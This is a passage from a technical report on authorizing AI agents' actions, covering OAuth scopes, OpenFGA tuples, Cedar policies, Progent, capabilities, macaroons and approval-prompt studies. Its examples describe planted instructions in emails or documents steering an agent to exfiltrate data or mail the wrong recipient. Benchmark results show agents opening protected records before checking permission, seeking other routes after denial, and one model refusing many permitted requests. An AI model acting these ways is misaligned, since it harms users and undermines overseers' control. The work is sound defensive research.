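| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved |
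|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% |

The errors compound, because a task usually fails if any of its tools is missing. If each of three tools has a 57% chance of approval, all three are approved only about 19% of the time (0.57³). El Helou and colleagues found that the matcher wrongly withheld access in 78% of cases for three-tool tasks, close to the 81% this calculation implies. On a public data set whose requests often spelled out each step, unlike "Send Alex the launch plan", the matcher approved 86% of the needed tools for three-tool tasks.

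Scopes are also coarser than IBAC's tuples. Even a perfect matcher would give Planner the "send mail" scope without settling which Alex may receive the mail. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues object to OAuth for this reason in *PAuth*. They want a request to transfer $100 to Bob to authorize only that transfer. The IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft standard, would make the approved task a separate object, so that a service can trace tokens to it and stop issuing them when the task ends. It leaves checks on individual actions to another layer.

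### Permissions for a task, a session or always

The user can also decide how far a permission reaches. OpenFGA shows how to store three choices that an application might offer when an agent first needs a tool:

| Alice's choice | Subject of the tuple | What the permission covers |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for this task | `task:41` | this request |
| Allow for this session | `session:7#task` | every task in the session |
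| Always allow | `agent:planner#task` | every task linked to Planner |

The permission can cover a whole tool or one target within it, such as a single Slack channel. It can also expire after a set time, such as ten minutes, or a set number of calls. For Alice's request, one call to one address would be enough. Auth0 warns that a permission outlives its task if the application doesn't delete its tuples, so an expiry time is a useful backup.

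When several people share an agent, Auth0's sample code can let the agent use permissions from one person's task while working for another. The code checks that the user started the task, but its check on each tool includes only the agent and the tool. If Bob's open task allowed Planner to send mail, the tool check would also pass while Planner was working for Alice. OpenFGA's version avoids this by including the task in the check.

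Many people choose broad standing permissions when they can. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a permission prompt. Some of these rules allow any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything.

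Other people avoid committing themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a scripted, simulated day, which took about 11 minutes on average. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

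The group with rules blocked 40% of the excessive actions, while the group that decided on every action blocked 60% and the group with a model's help blocked 54%. Participants in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had explicitly approved 133.

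It isn't clear why this group approved so much. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is also imperfect, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, and the difference from the model-assisted group was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, a rule that requires the agent to ask for approval helps only if the user judges the request well.

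### "Prepare for my meeting"

Some requests name no file, person or action. If Alice says "Prepare for my meeting", she might want a summary of the launch plan, background on the attendees or a reminder to someone who still has to send her figures. The parser can't list the objects in advance, because nobody knows which ones matter until Planner has opened the calendar. In strict mode, Planner would have to stop repeatedly for approval. Permissive mode would grant calendar access, contact lookup, document search and research on the attendees from the start.

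Even that harmless-sounding list can be enough for a leak. Potti cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Searching documents gives Planner both private data and text from strangers. Researching attendees on the web gives it a way to send data out, because a web request can carry stolen text in its URL.

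Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first. For Alice's meeting, the initial grant could let Planner read her calendar and the documents she may view, but report only to her. It couldn't send mail or open web pages. Having looked around, Planner would search for an adequate plan π that fits the permissions it already has:

A(π) ⊆ G

A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs, and G is the current grant. Summarizing plan-v3 for Alice needs only permissions in G. Writing to Alex Reed for the missing figures needs a permission outside G, so Planner would propose that step and wait for approval. Alice gets fewer interruptions than in strict mode, and a planted instruction can't directly send information outside the company, though it could still distort the summary she reads.

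Zhou and Zhang's distinction between evidence and approval applies here too. Planner can use what it learns while exploring to settle a choice within the grant, but not to enlarge the grant. If Alice has allowed one message to whichever Alex is attending, the calendar can show that this is Alex Reed, but a line in the agenda can't authorize a copy to Alex Moss. Zhou and Zhang add that limiting a source to short answers doesn't solve this problem. If the question is whether a draft may leave the company, a one-word "yes" from the wrong source can release it.

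This distinction protects Alice only if the grant is narrow. If the agent may send mail to anyone, writing to an attacker's address is a choice within the grant. The three attacks that IBAC's permissive mode let through succeeded in this way.

Alice may well need to expand the grant, and she can do this herself. Auth0 gives the example of a user who asks an agent to schedule a meeting and then asks it to send the agenda as well. A new parser call that reads only the follow-up message could add the missing tuple. If Alice has closed the application, the agent can send a request to her phone and wait for her answer.

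People who build these systems don't consider the general problem solved. In their 2026 talk *From Scopes To Intent*, Hingnikar and Aguiar said that inferring intent is still an unsolved problem. They also quoted Karl McGuinness's advice to "lead with containment" when nobody can predict an agent's steps. For Planner, that means limits on network access and outgoing mail that still apply if the parser grants too many permissions.

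### How carefully people read approval prompts

Strict mode and staged grants both depend on Alice to approve additions. Potti expects users to approve prerequisites such as file search "without hesitation". They probably would, but people who get used to approving without hesitation may also approve things they shouldn't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts.

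Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone proves little because most of the commands are probably safe. In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and swap a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt per session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, which checks each action with a separate model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

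Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. People might be more careful with their own files, though the steep drop over a session would still be a concern.

Reports of real incidents show the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

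Better prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 960 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one, the user had said to send an auditor summary totals only, but the attachment contained raw invoice rows. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file name looked ordinary, so nothing in the final step revealed the problem. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

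| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more of the relevant facts. Organizing them helped further, but that gain could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Someone who sees a dangerous request once a month will probably do worse, because these volunteers knew that their job was to review requests and each judged only 12.

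A refusal may also cover less than the user intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a user denies permission. Refusing to let an agent read a password file doesn't tell it to avoid every step that needs the password. Temporary tuples work better here because any other route also fails unless it has a matching tuple.

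The best time for Alice to confirm the file and the recipient is before the software writes any tuples. If the prompt shows the whole grant beside her own words, she can see that the parser has chosen Alex Moss and correct it. Later prompts would then cover only requests for more permission. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to a proposal like this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts, although they may reject a plan simply because they dislike the approach.

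## Rules over attributes and circumstances

Some limits on an agent should apply to every request. A company might forbid sending internal plans to outside addresses, no matter who asks or which agent sends them. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) suits limits like this because its rules describe kinds of people, objects and circumstances without naming individual ones.

In the guide by Hu and colleagues, an attribute is a name with a value, such as "department: cardiology", and environment conditions are circumstances that the system can detect for itself, such as the time of day. A rule is then a function that returns true or false:

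permit(s, o, a, e) ∈ {true, false}

Here s and o are the attributes of the subject and the object, a is the requested action and e is the environment. Access control lists and roles are special cases, since a list tests only the subject's identity and a role-based rule tests only the subject's role. ABAC rules can combine any number of tests. One of Hu and colleagues' examples first lets all employees read a file, then limits access to employees on one project, and then to those employees during office hours.

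### From XACML to Cedar

The standards body OASIS outlined the approach in 2003 in a language called XACML. Route Fifty (2013), a news site for local government, reported that developers then built ABAC systems without common requirements, because nobody had published a formal definition or guidance. Hu and colleagues wrote their guide to fill that gap. XACML uses separate components to intercept the request, fetch the attributes and evaluate the rules. An AI agent should not do any of these jobs for its own requests.

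Cedar is a newer, open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A policy in AWS's *Example 1* lets employees view their own salaries:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"viewSalary",
  resource
) when { principal == resource.owner };
```

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and a single matching `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that a program can translate policies exactly into logic. An engineer who tidies up policies can therefore check that the new ones grant the same permissions as the old.

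### Alice's request as attribute rules

Suppose the company labels plan-v3 "internal" and plan-board "board". Alice has clearance for internal documents, and Bob has clearance for both kinds. Trusted software attaches the requesting user and the recipient to each request, in a part that Cedar calls the context. Two policies can then govern what Mailer sends:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"mailer",
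  action == Action::"send",
  resource
) when {
  context.requester.clearances.contains(resource.label)
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send",
  resource
) unless {
  resource.label == "public" ||
  context.recipient.organization == "our-company"
};
```

| | To Alex Reed | To Alex Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends plan-v3 | allowed | denied |
| Alice sends plan-board | denied | denied |
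| Bob sends plan-v3 | allowed | denied |
| Bob sends plan-board | allowed | denied |

Bob's clearance has no effect on Alice's request, because the policy tests the requester's attributes, not Planner's other access. The `forbid` policy also prevents the most damaging wrong-object action. If Planner picks Alex Moss by mistake, the plan stays inside the company. But if Alice did mean Alex Moss, the policy still blocks her request until someone adds an exception for the agency.

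A small change in a rule's wording can change what it allows. If the engineer had forbidden only documents labeled "internal" from leaving the company, Bob could have sent plan-board to the agency.

The policies never test whether Alice has delegated anything to Planner. An engineer could add an attribute for that, but delegation is a relationship, which attribute rules handle less well.

### Amounts, hours and nested folders

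An attribute rule can cover every payment below $500 with one comparison, whereas a graph can't hold a separate tuple for each. Attribute rules can check times and locations just as easily. The `forbid` policy also covers anyone the agency hires later, as long as the directory records their employer correctly.

Chains of relationships are harder to express in attribute rules. For example, Alice may view plan-v3 because she belongs to a team that may view the folder containing it. *Efficient and Extensible Policy Mining for Relationship-Based Access Control* (2019) points out that an expression in a traditional attribute language such as XACML follows at most one attribute, as in `subject.department`. Getting from a plan to its folder, then to a team and its members, takes several steps, and the number isn't known in advance if teams can contain other teams.

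Cedar narrows this gap with an operator, `in`, that tests whether something belongs to a group or container. One of Cedar's *Policy examples* lets Alice do anything with the photos in a particular album. But AWS requires the application to supply all the entities that a decision needs, so software outside Cedar has to work out which teams and folders are relevant. Cutler and colleagues report that Cedar performs far better than OpenFGA, but a company choosing between them should include the time its own software spends collecting those entities. Several of the researchers work for Amazon, which developed Cedar.

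Finding out who has access to an object can be slow under attribute rules. Hu and colleagues warn that an auditor may have to simulate a request from every known person to learn who can open one document. Planner has a similar problem when it searches for launch plans that Alice may view, because the system may have to test the candidates one by one.

### When attributes can replace a graph

Researchers have long disagreed about whether relationship-based control adds anything to ABAC, since an attribute can record a relationship. *Classifying and Comparing Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control* (Ahmed, Sandhu and Park, 2017) shows that the answer depends on what kinds of values an attribute can have. A value can be plain data, such as an age, or another entity, such as a photo's owner. A structured value groups several items, such as a security label and the person who assigned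 it.

| Values that attributes may take | Compared with a relationship graph |
|---|---|
| Plain data only | can't record relationships |
| Entities only | equivalent to a basic graph |
| Entities and plain data | equivalent to a graph whose nodes have attributes |
| Structured values of both kinds | equivalent to a graph whose nodes and edges have structured attributes |

They also show that attributes with a fixed list of possible values can't match a graph that keeps gaining new users or files. Their proofs are sketches, and they deliberately leave policy languages out of the comparison. Two systems can therefore be equivalent in this sense if they can record the same facts, even when one can express a rule that the other can't.

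Ahmed and colleagues describe two ways to handle chains of relationships. In their example, Carol owns a photo, Alice is Carol's friend, and Bob is Alice's friend. The photo is open to its owner and the owner's friends.

- **Attribute chaining** works out friend(owner(photo)) during each check and finds Alice.
- **A composite attribute** stores the answer beforehand, as friendOfOwner(photo) = {Alice}.

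Chaining takes polynomial time for each check but constant time for each change to a relationship. Composite attributes reverse these times. They also have to record how each person qualifies. Suppose John is a friend of Alice's friends Carol and Amy. If he and Amy fall out, he is still a friend of a friend through Carol, so the stored value must list both paths.

The company could store a finished list of viewers with plan-v3, so that each check would need only one lookup. But when Alice left the launch team, software would have to correct the list on every document in every folder the team could view. Until a document's list was corrected, Planner could still open that document for her. Ahmed and colleagues recommend composite attributes where relationships hardly change, chaining where they are dense and change often, and a mixture of the two for cases in between. For example, two stored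 two-step attributes can cover a four-step chain.

Even chaining covers only as many steps as the rule's author writes out, while OpenFGA's `viewer from parent` rule has no such limit. For a company with deeply nested teams and folders, this is a better reason to keep a graph than any difference in what the two methods can record.

Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026), in *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, treat both methods as rules over conditions that are true or false. A condition might test a role, or it might test whether the requester owns the folder that contains a file. For Alice's request, let c₁ mean that the requester has clearance for the document, and c₂ that the message would take a non-public document outside the company. The two conditions make four possible situations, and the company wants to allow only the one where c₁ is true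 and c₂ is false. A rule that permits c₁ and a rule that denies c₂ achieve this if denials override permissions:

allowed = {situations where c₁ is true} \ {situations where c₂ is true}

If permissions overrode denials instead, and the system denied everything else by default, the second rule would have no effect. So a company that moves its policies to another system has to compare how the two systems resolve conflicts, as well as what their conditions can test.

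Conditions on tuples blur the line between relationship-based and attribute-based control. A tuple that lets Planner act for Bob until five o'clock is, in Ahmed and colleagues' terms, an edge with an attribute. *Greedy and Evolutionary Algorithms for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* (2017) starts from attributes instead, presenting ORAL, a relationship-based language that extends ABAC. In practice, a condition limits only its own tuple, so a requester can still get access through another tuple that has no condition, whereas a `forbid` policy applies however the requester got access. This difference favors keeping memberships, folders and delegations in the graph and writing company-wide prohibitions as attribute rules.

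### Rules for an agent's tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply attribute-style rules to the calls an agent makes to its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For Alice's request, a policy might contain this rule:

`allow send_email when { to == "alex.reed@company.example" and attachment == "plan-v3" }`

Progent allows a tool call only if at least one `allow` rule for that tool matches and no `forbid` rule does. A rule's conditions can compare arguments with fixed values or patterns, so a rule can block every address outside the company. But the conditions can't test the label on plan-v3, or who asked for it, unless the tool takes that information as an argument.

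As in the systems that derive permissions from a request, a language model writes the first policy from what the user asked for. It then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Progent adds a check on those changes. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a solver (a program that decides logical formulas) tests whether the new policy P′ satisfies:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, while any other change needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email.

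1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted on Slack. Reading mail and posting on Slack are new permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy now allows messages only to that name, which is a narrowing and needs no approval.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the policy model into proposing permission to send email, the solver flags an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

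Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark, and the agents finished about as many tasks as before. In these runs the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates reflect how well the model wrote policies. When the researchers switched updates off, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none succeeded, though ordinary users may not review them so carefully. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few to read.

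*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text may loosen a policy through an update. The solver prevents silent expansion, but somebody still has to refuse it. Shi and colleagues accept that an ambiguous request can produce too broad a policy. They also exclude attacks that stay within the permitted calls, such as text that steers an agent toward one seller's product.

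In their AgentDojo runs, agents could use non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task. That is reasonable when the danger is a planted instruction to send something or pay someone, but in many companies reading a record can itself break the rules.

### Who supplies the attributes

A correct rule gives the wrong answer if one of its attributes is false. Under an access control list, Hu and colleagues explain, the object's owner decides who gets in. Under ABAC, the decision also depends on everyone who issues attributes. They want the security department to set clearances, and no employee to be able to change their own. Nor should a requester be able to edit an object's attributes to get a different decision. An agent needs the same restrictions:

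| Attribute | Who should supply it | What could happen if Planner supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting user | the software that received Alice's message | Planner names Bob |
| Plan's label | the document system | Planner relabels plan-board "internal" |
| Recipient's organization | the company directory | Planner believes an email claiming that Alex Moss is an employee |
| Time | the server's clock | an expired permission keeps working |
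| Purpose | often nobody but Planner | any plausible reason passes |

Documents that an agent creates need attributes too. When Planner summarizes plan-board, software that tracks what Planner has read should label the summary "board". Hu and colleagues suggest recording how reliable an attribute is so that a rule can test it. For instance, Mailer might accept a recipient's organization only if someone has confirmed it in the past month.

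Purpose is the hardest attribute to verify. Suppose a rule lets support staff open a customer's record only to resolve a complaint. A server can detect the time of a request, but it can't distinguish a read for a complaint from a read for a sales campaign. An employee who gives a false reason is accountable for it. Planner, however, writes its reason based on text that may include a planted instruction, and whoever planted the instruction can also supply a suitable purpose.

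The best remedy is to replace the stated purpose with a fact that somebody else has recorded. The rule could require an open complaint from that customer, assigned to Alice, which turns purpose into a relationship that the system can check in the graph. A task can serve the same function if trusted software created it from Alice's own words before Planner read anything else. Neither the complaint nor the task controls what Planner does with the record after opening it, so a rule for outgoing mail still has to keep the customer's details out of a sales email.

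### Leaving the model to find the facts

Many companies give an agent broad access and expect it to work out what each requester is allowed to do. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) measures how well this works, using 100 tasks that each have two versions. In nearly all of them, both versions contain the same request, and only a fact in the company's records makes it permitted in one and forbidden in the other. To pass, a model has to complete the permitted version and do no harm in either.

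In one example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy allows the agent to open the confidential bank details only after confirming that somebody has verified the recipient. A careful agent reads the policy, finds that the verification failed and stops. A hastier agent requests the policy and the bank details together, then refuses to pay. Its refusal is correct, but it has already read a record it had no right to open.

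Zhao and Lin tested 11 model configurations, including these four:

| Model | Pairs passed | Forbidden read but no worse harm | Forbidden action or disclosure | Permitted work completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 59.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 63.1% |

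The two leading models are effectively tied but have opposite faults. Gemini 4 Neon looks at everything at once and then decides well. GPT 6.2 Astra usually reads the policy first, but it refuses or defers nearly a third of permitted requests, often without opening the record that would have settled the matter.

Across all models, in 78.3% of violations in the forbidden versions, the model read protected records before checking whether it was allowed to open them. In another 12.4%, it acted or disclosed information before it had enough evidence, and in 9.3% it had enough evidence but made the wrong decision. These shares depend on the mix of tasks, 42 of which restrict reading. Zhao and Lin also used trial runs to choose which tasks to keep, so the pattern of failures is more informative than the exact scores.

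They ran a more controlled experiment on new tasks that they had fixed before any model saw them. Some runs included a checklist of about sixty words that named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, but not whether those conditions held. On the 12 tasks that restricted reading, the models passed this share of pairs:

| Model | Request alone | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 86.1% | 100% |
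| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 58.3% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 30.6% | 97.2% |

The models could find the facts and apply the rule, but without the checklist they often failed to identify a record as restricted before opening it. The experiment was small, and across all 24 tasks only Doubao's improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Zhao and Lin didn't test a general reminder to check authorization first, which would be much easier to deploy than a checklist for each task.

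Somebody who knows enough to write the checklist can often write an attribute rule instead. The server that holds the bank details can look up the recipient's verification and refuse the read if it failed, so the order of the model's calls no longer matters. The benchmark gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If Zhao and Lin had ignored violations that were only reads, Gemini 4 Neon would have passed 92.7% of pairs. GPT 6.2 Astra would have passed only 64.8%, because no server can make a model finish work that it wrongly refuses. Zhao and Lin also consider enforcement by the company's systems necessary. Their tasks contained no planted instructions, and such instructions would give a company even less reason to rely on the model's judgment.

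The most common deciding question, in 26 of the 100 tasks, was whether the request concerned the right record or person. Attribute rules can settle this when the right record differs from the wrong one in a recorded attribute, such as its owner, but they can't determine which of two colleagues called Alex the user means.

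## Capabilities and tokens that carry permission

With a relationship graph or an attribute rule, a program asks for a file by name and a guard looks up whether the program may use it. With capabilities, the program instead presents a reference that already includes permission to use the file.

Dennis and Van Horn described the idea in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), a paper about machines that run several people's programs at once. Each computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Every entry points to an object and states what the computation may do with it, for example:

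| Entry | Object | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a sorting program | execute |
| 2 | a table of wages | read |
| 3 | a results file | read and write |

The computation refers to each object by its position in the list. It can read the object at entry 2 but can't write to it, and it can't refer to an object that isn't on the list. Only the supervisor, the trusted core of the system, can change the list, so a program can't forge an entry.

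### Joining the name to the permission

Access lists and capabilities differ in how programs refer to objects. An access list is stored with its object and points to users, so programs need a separate way to refer to the object, usually a file name. A capability points from the program to the object, so it both identifies the object and permits its use. The access matrix leaves out this difference, along with how permissions change, which makes access lists and capabilities look like the same table stored by column or by row. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this supposed equivalence the "Equivalence Myth".

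Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program opens a file, it supplies a name but no credential, and the operating system decides from the permissions the program already has. Their argument that capabilities prevent confused deputies runs roughly as follows:

1. A deputy holds authority from several parties.
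2. Every request for access has to identify an object.
3. If names carry no authority, one party can supply the name and another the authority.
4. A deputy is confused when it combines a name from someone who may not use the object with authority from someone who may.
5. If handing over a capability is the only way to identify an object, someone who may not use the object can't identify it to the deputy.
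6. The deputy therefore never receives a name that it could combine with the wrong authority.

With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would work like this:

1. The staff give the compiler a capability to write to the statistics file, and the compiler uses it only for statistics.
2. A customer runs the compiler and hands it a capability to write to the file that should receive the debugging output.
3. The compiler writes the debugging output through the customer's capability and the statistics through its own.
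4. A customer who wants to overwrite the billing file has no capability for it. Typing "(SYSX)BILL" supplies only text, which opens nothing.

The argument fails if the deputy also accepts plain names and looks them up with its own permissions. Miller and colleagues concede that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. They compare some capability systems to a key ring and warn that a program that tries every key until one works can still become a confused deputy.

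Capabilities also have less of an advantage over access lists than they did in 2003. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate requester, but OpenFGA's task principals now do much the same. A graph check that specifies the requesting user also stops Planner from using Bob's permission for Alice. However, trusted software must attach the right user's name to every such check. Capabilities don't need this step because the permission arrives with the object.

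### When a click is the grant

A file picker can turn a user's choice into a capability. Suppose a photo editor has no access to the disk. When the user wants to open a picture, the operating system displays the files, the user selects one, and the system gives the editor access to that file alone. Selecting the file grants the permission, so the user doesn't need to answer a separate prompt.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extends this idea to cameras, location, the clipboard and data held by other applications. Each resource provides a button, called an access control gadget, that applications can embed. When a user clicks the camera gadget, the system takes one picture and passes it to the application. The application can't save the permission and use the camera later, when it may be pointing at something else.

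The click has to be genuine, and the user has to see what they are clicking. The operating system therefore prevents applications from faking clicks or covering part of an active gadget. It also activates a gadget only after the gadget has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an application can't move or reveal one just as the user clicks. Roesner and colleagues also built a picker for content from other applications. The requesting application receives only the item the user picks, and the picker gets no access to that item.

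Their study of popular Android applications found that only 5% needed permanent access to such resources. Two user studies, with 139 and 186 participants, indicated that this approach matched people's expectations better than existing systems did.

The design also lets a spoken command grant permission. "Take a picture" works well because it requires no choice between objects, but "Send Alex the launch plan" requires two such choices. Roesner and colleagues exclude from their threat model cases where one application gives another the wrong content, as when Planner gives Mailer a plan that Alice didn't mean.

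### When a model does the choosing

Alice's five words contain no capabilities, so some component has to find the ones she means. If Planner does this, it converts names into permissions, which capabilities are meant to avoid. An outsider could plant a line in an email that describes another of Alice's files, and Planner could find the matching capability and use Alice's authority on the file the outsider named.

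The company can keep some of the benefit by starting a separate instance of Planner for each request and giving it only the requesting user's capabilities. An instance working for Alice would then have no capability for plan-board, so planted wording could not make it open the file. If one instance held both users' capabilities, the language model would have to choose which ones to use.

Mailer can also work with much less access. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) illustrates this with two Unix commands, `cp` and `cat`. `cp` copies files and receives only their names, so it needs permission to find and open them itself. `cat` can receive a file that the user's command shell has already opened, so it doesn't need that permission. If Planner gives Mailer an open, read-only copy of plan-v3 and a capability to write to one address, an instruction planted in the plan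 can't make Mailer fetch another file. But if Planner has picked Alex Moss by mistake, Mailer will still send him the plan.

Trusted software could let Alice's own choice grant the permission again by showing her a picker. She would see Alex Reed and Alex Moss listed with their employers, and clicking one would create a capability to send one message to that person's address. Planner could request the picker, but the names and addresses would have to come from the company directory. Otherwise, a planted instruction could get Planner to list Moss's address under Reed's name.

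A picker may also hold people's attention better than a permission prompt because Alice can't just click "yes", though she could still click the first name in the list out of habit. For outgoing files, the picker should appear even when the search finds only one match, so that Alice can notice if it isn't the plan she meant.

### Narrowing a macaroon

A C-list works inside one computer, where the operating system protects it. Planner and Mailer may run on different companies' machines, so permission has to travel between them as data. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, before passing it on.

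Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Suppose the mail service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for Alice's task. Trusted software then adds two caveats:

| Message | Code |
|---|---|
| id: an identifier for the macaroon | t₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
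| c₁: attachment is plan-v3 | t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁) |
| c₂: recipient is alex.reed@company.example | t₂ = HMAC(t₁, c₂) |

Each code becomes the key for the next line. Mailer receives the three messages and the last code, t₂, but not t₀ or t₁. When Mailer tries to send an email, the mail service does the following:

1. It uses the identifier to find K.
2. It recalculates t₀, t₁ and t₂ from the messages in the macaroon.
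3. It compares its own t₂ with the one it received. If anyone has altered or removed a caveat, the two don't match and the request fails.
4. It tests both caveats against the email. An email with plan-v3 to Alex Reed passes, and one to Alex Moss fails.

Mailer can't remove the recipient caveat, because it would have to present t₁, which it doesn't have and can't calculate from t₂. But it can add a caveat, such as a one-minute time limit, by computing HMAC(t₂, c₃). Adding a caveat that names Alex Moss wouldn't let Mailer write to him, because every caveat must hold and no message can satisfy both recipient caveats. Anyone holding a macaroon can narrow it this way without contacting the mail service. The trusted software must keep the original macaroon to itself, because t₀ alone permits any message.

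A caveat can also require a fresh proof from another service. For example, a macaroon that limits Mailer to one file and one address could also require the company's authorization graph to confirm that Alice may still view plan-v3.

Only a service that knows K can check the codes. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say that macaroons' only real advantages over earlier systems based on authorization logic are efficiency and ease of adoption. Biscuit, a related token format, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without the secret needed to issue one.

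Macaroons are also less widely used than their simplicity might suggest. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an article from the hosting company Fly.io, calls them "more talked about than implemented". Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as one reason not to use them.

### OAuth tokens and what they can specify

Online services mostly rely on OAuth. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a calendar service that requests access to a user's itinerary from an airline. The user approves the request at an authorization server, which gives the calendar service an access token. The calendar service presents the token to the airline and can keep using it while the user is offline.

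An ordinary access token again separates a resource's name from the permission to use it. The token's scope might be "read files", while the file's name is in the request. Suppose Planner holds tokens from both Alice and Bob. If Alice's token fails for plan-board and Planner's software retries with Bob's, Planner becomes a confused deputy.

Signed certificates used as capabilities can have a related problem. *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities* (Karp, 2026) gives the example of a user who has permission to query a resource and separate permission to update it. If a request uses the resource for two arguments, which Karp calls a corner case, the user can't indicate which permission belongs to which argument.

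RFC 9396, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets a program request something more specific than a scope. These "rich authorization requests" contain structured details, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. For Alice's email, the details might be:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "mail_message",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "identifier": "plan-v3",
  "recipient": "alex.reed@company.example"
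}]
```

The authorization server can show these details to Alice for approval and attach them to the token. Each service has to define its own types and fields, so a mail service that recognizes only "send mail" would need new software to enforce these details.

South and colleagues propose a token that also identifies the agent. Their design uses three linked tokens:

| Token | What it establishes |
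|---|---|
| User ID token | who the user is |
| Agent ID token | which agent is acting, and optionally its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | that this user has authorized this agent, with an expiry time and any limits |

The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens. A service can then confirm that Planner is acting for Alice and separate Planner's actions from hers in its logs. Information about the agent can matter too. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested that a person review the recording.

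Limits in the delegation token are optional, so a token can correctly identify Alice and Planner while permitting any email. South and colleagues suggest setting the limits by having a language model translate the user's plain instructions into structured rules, which the user then checks. They leave testing the accuracy of that translation to future work.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

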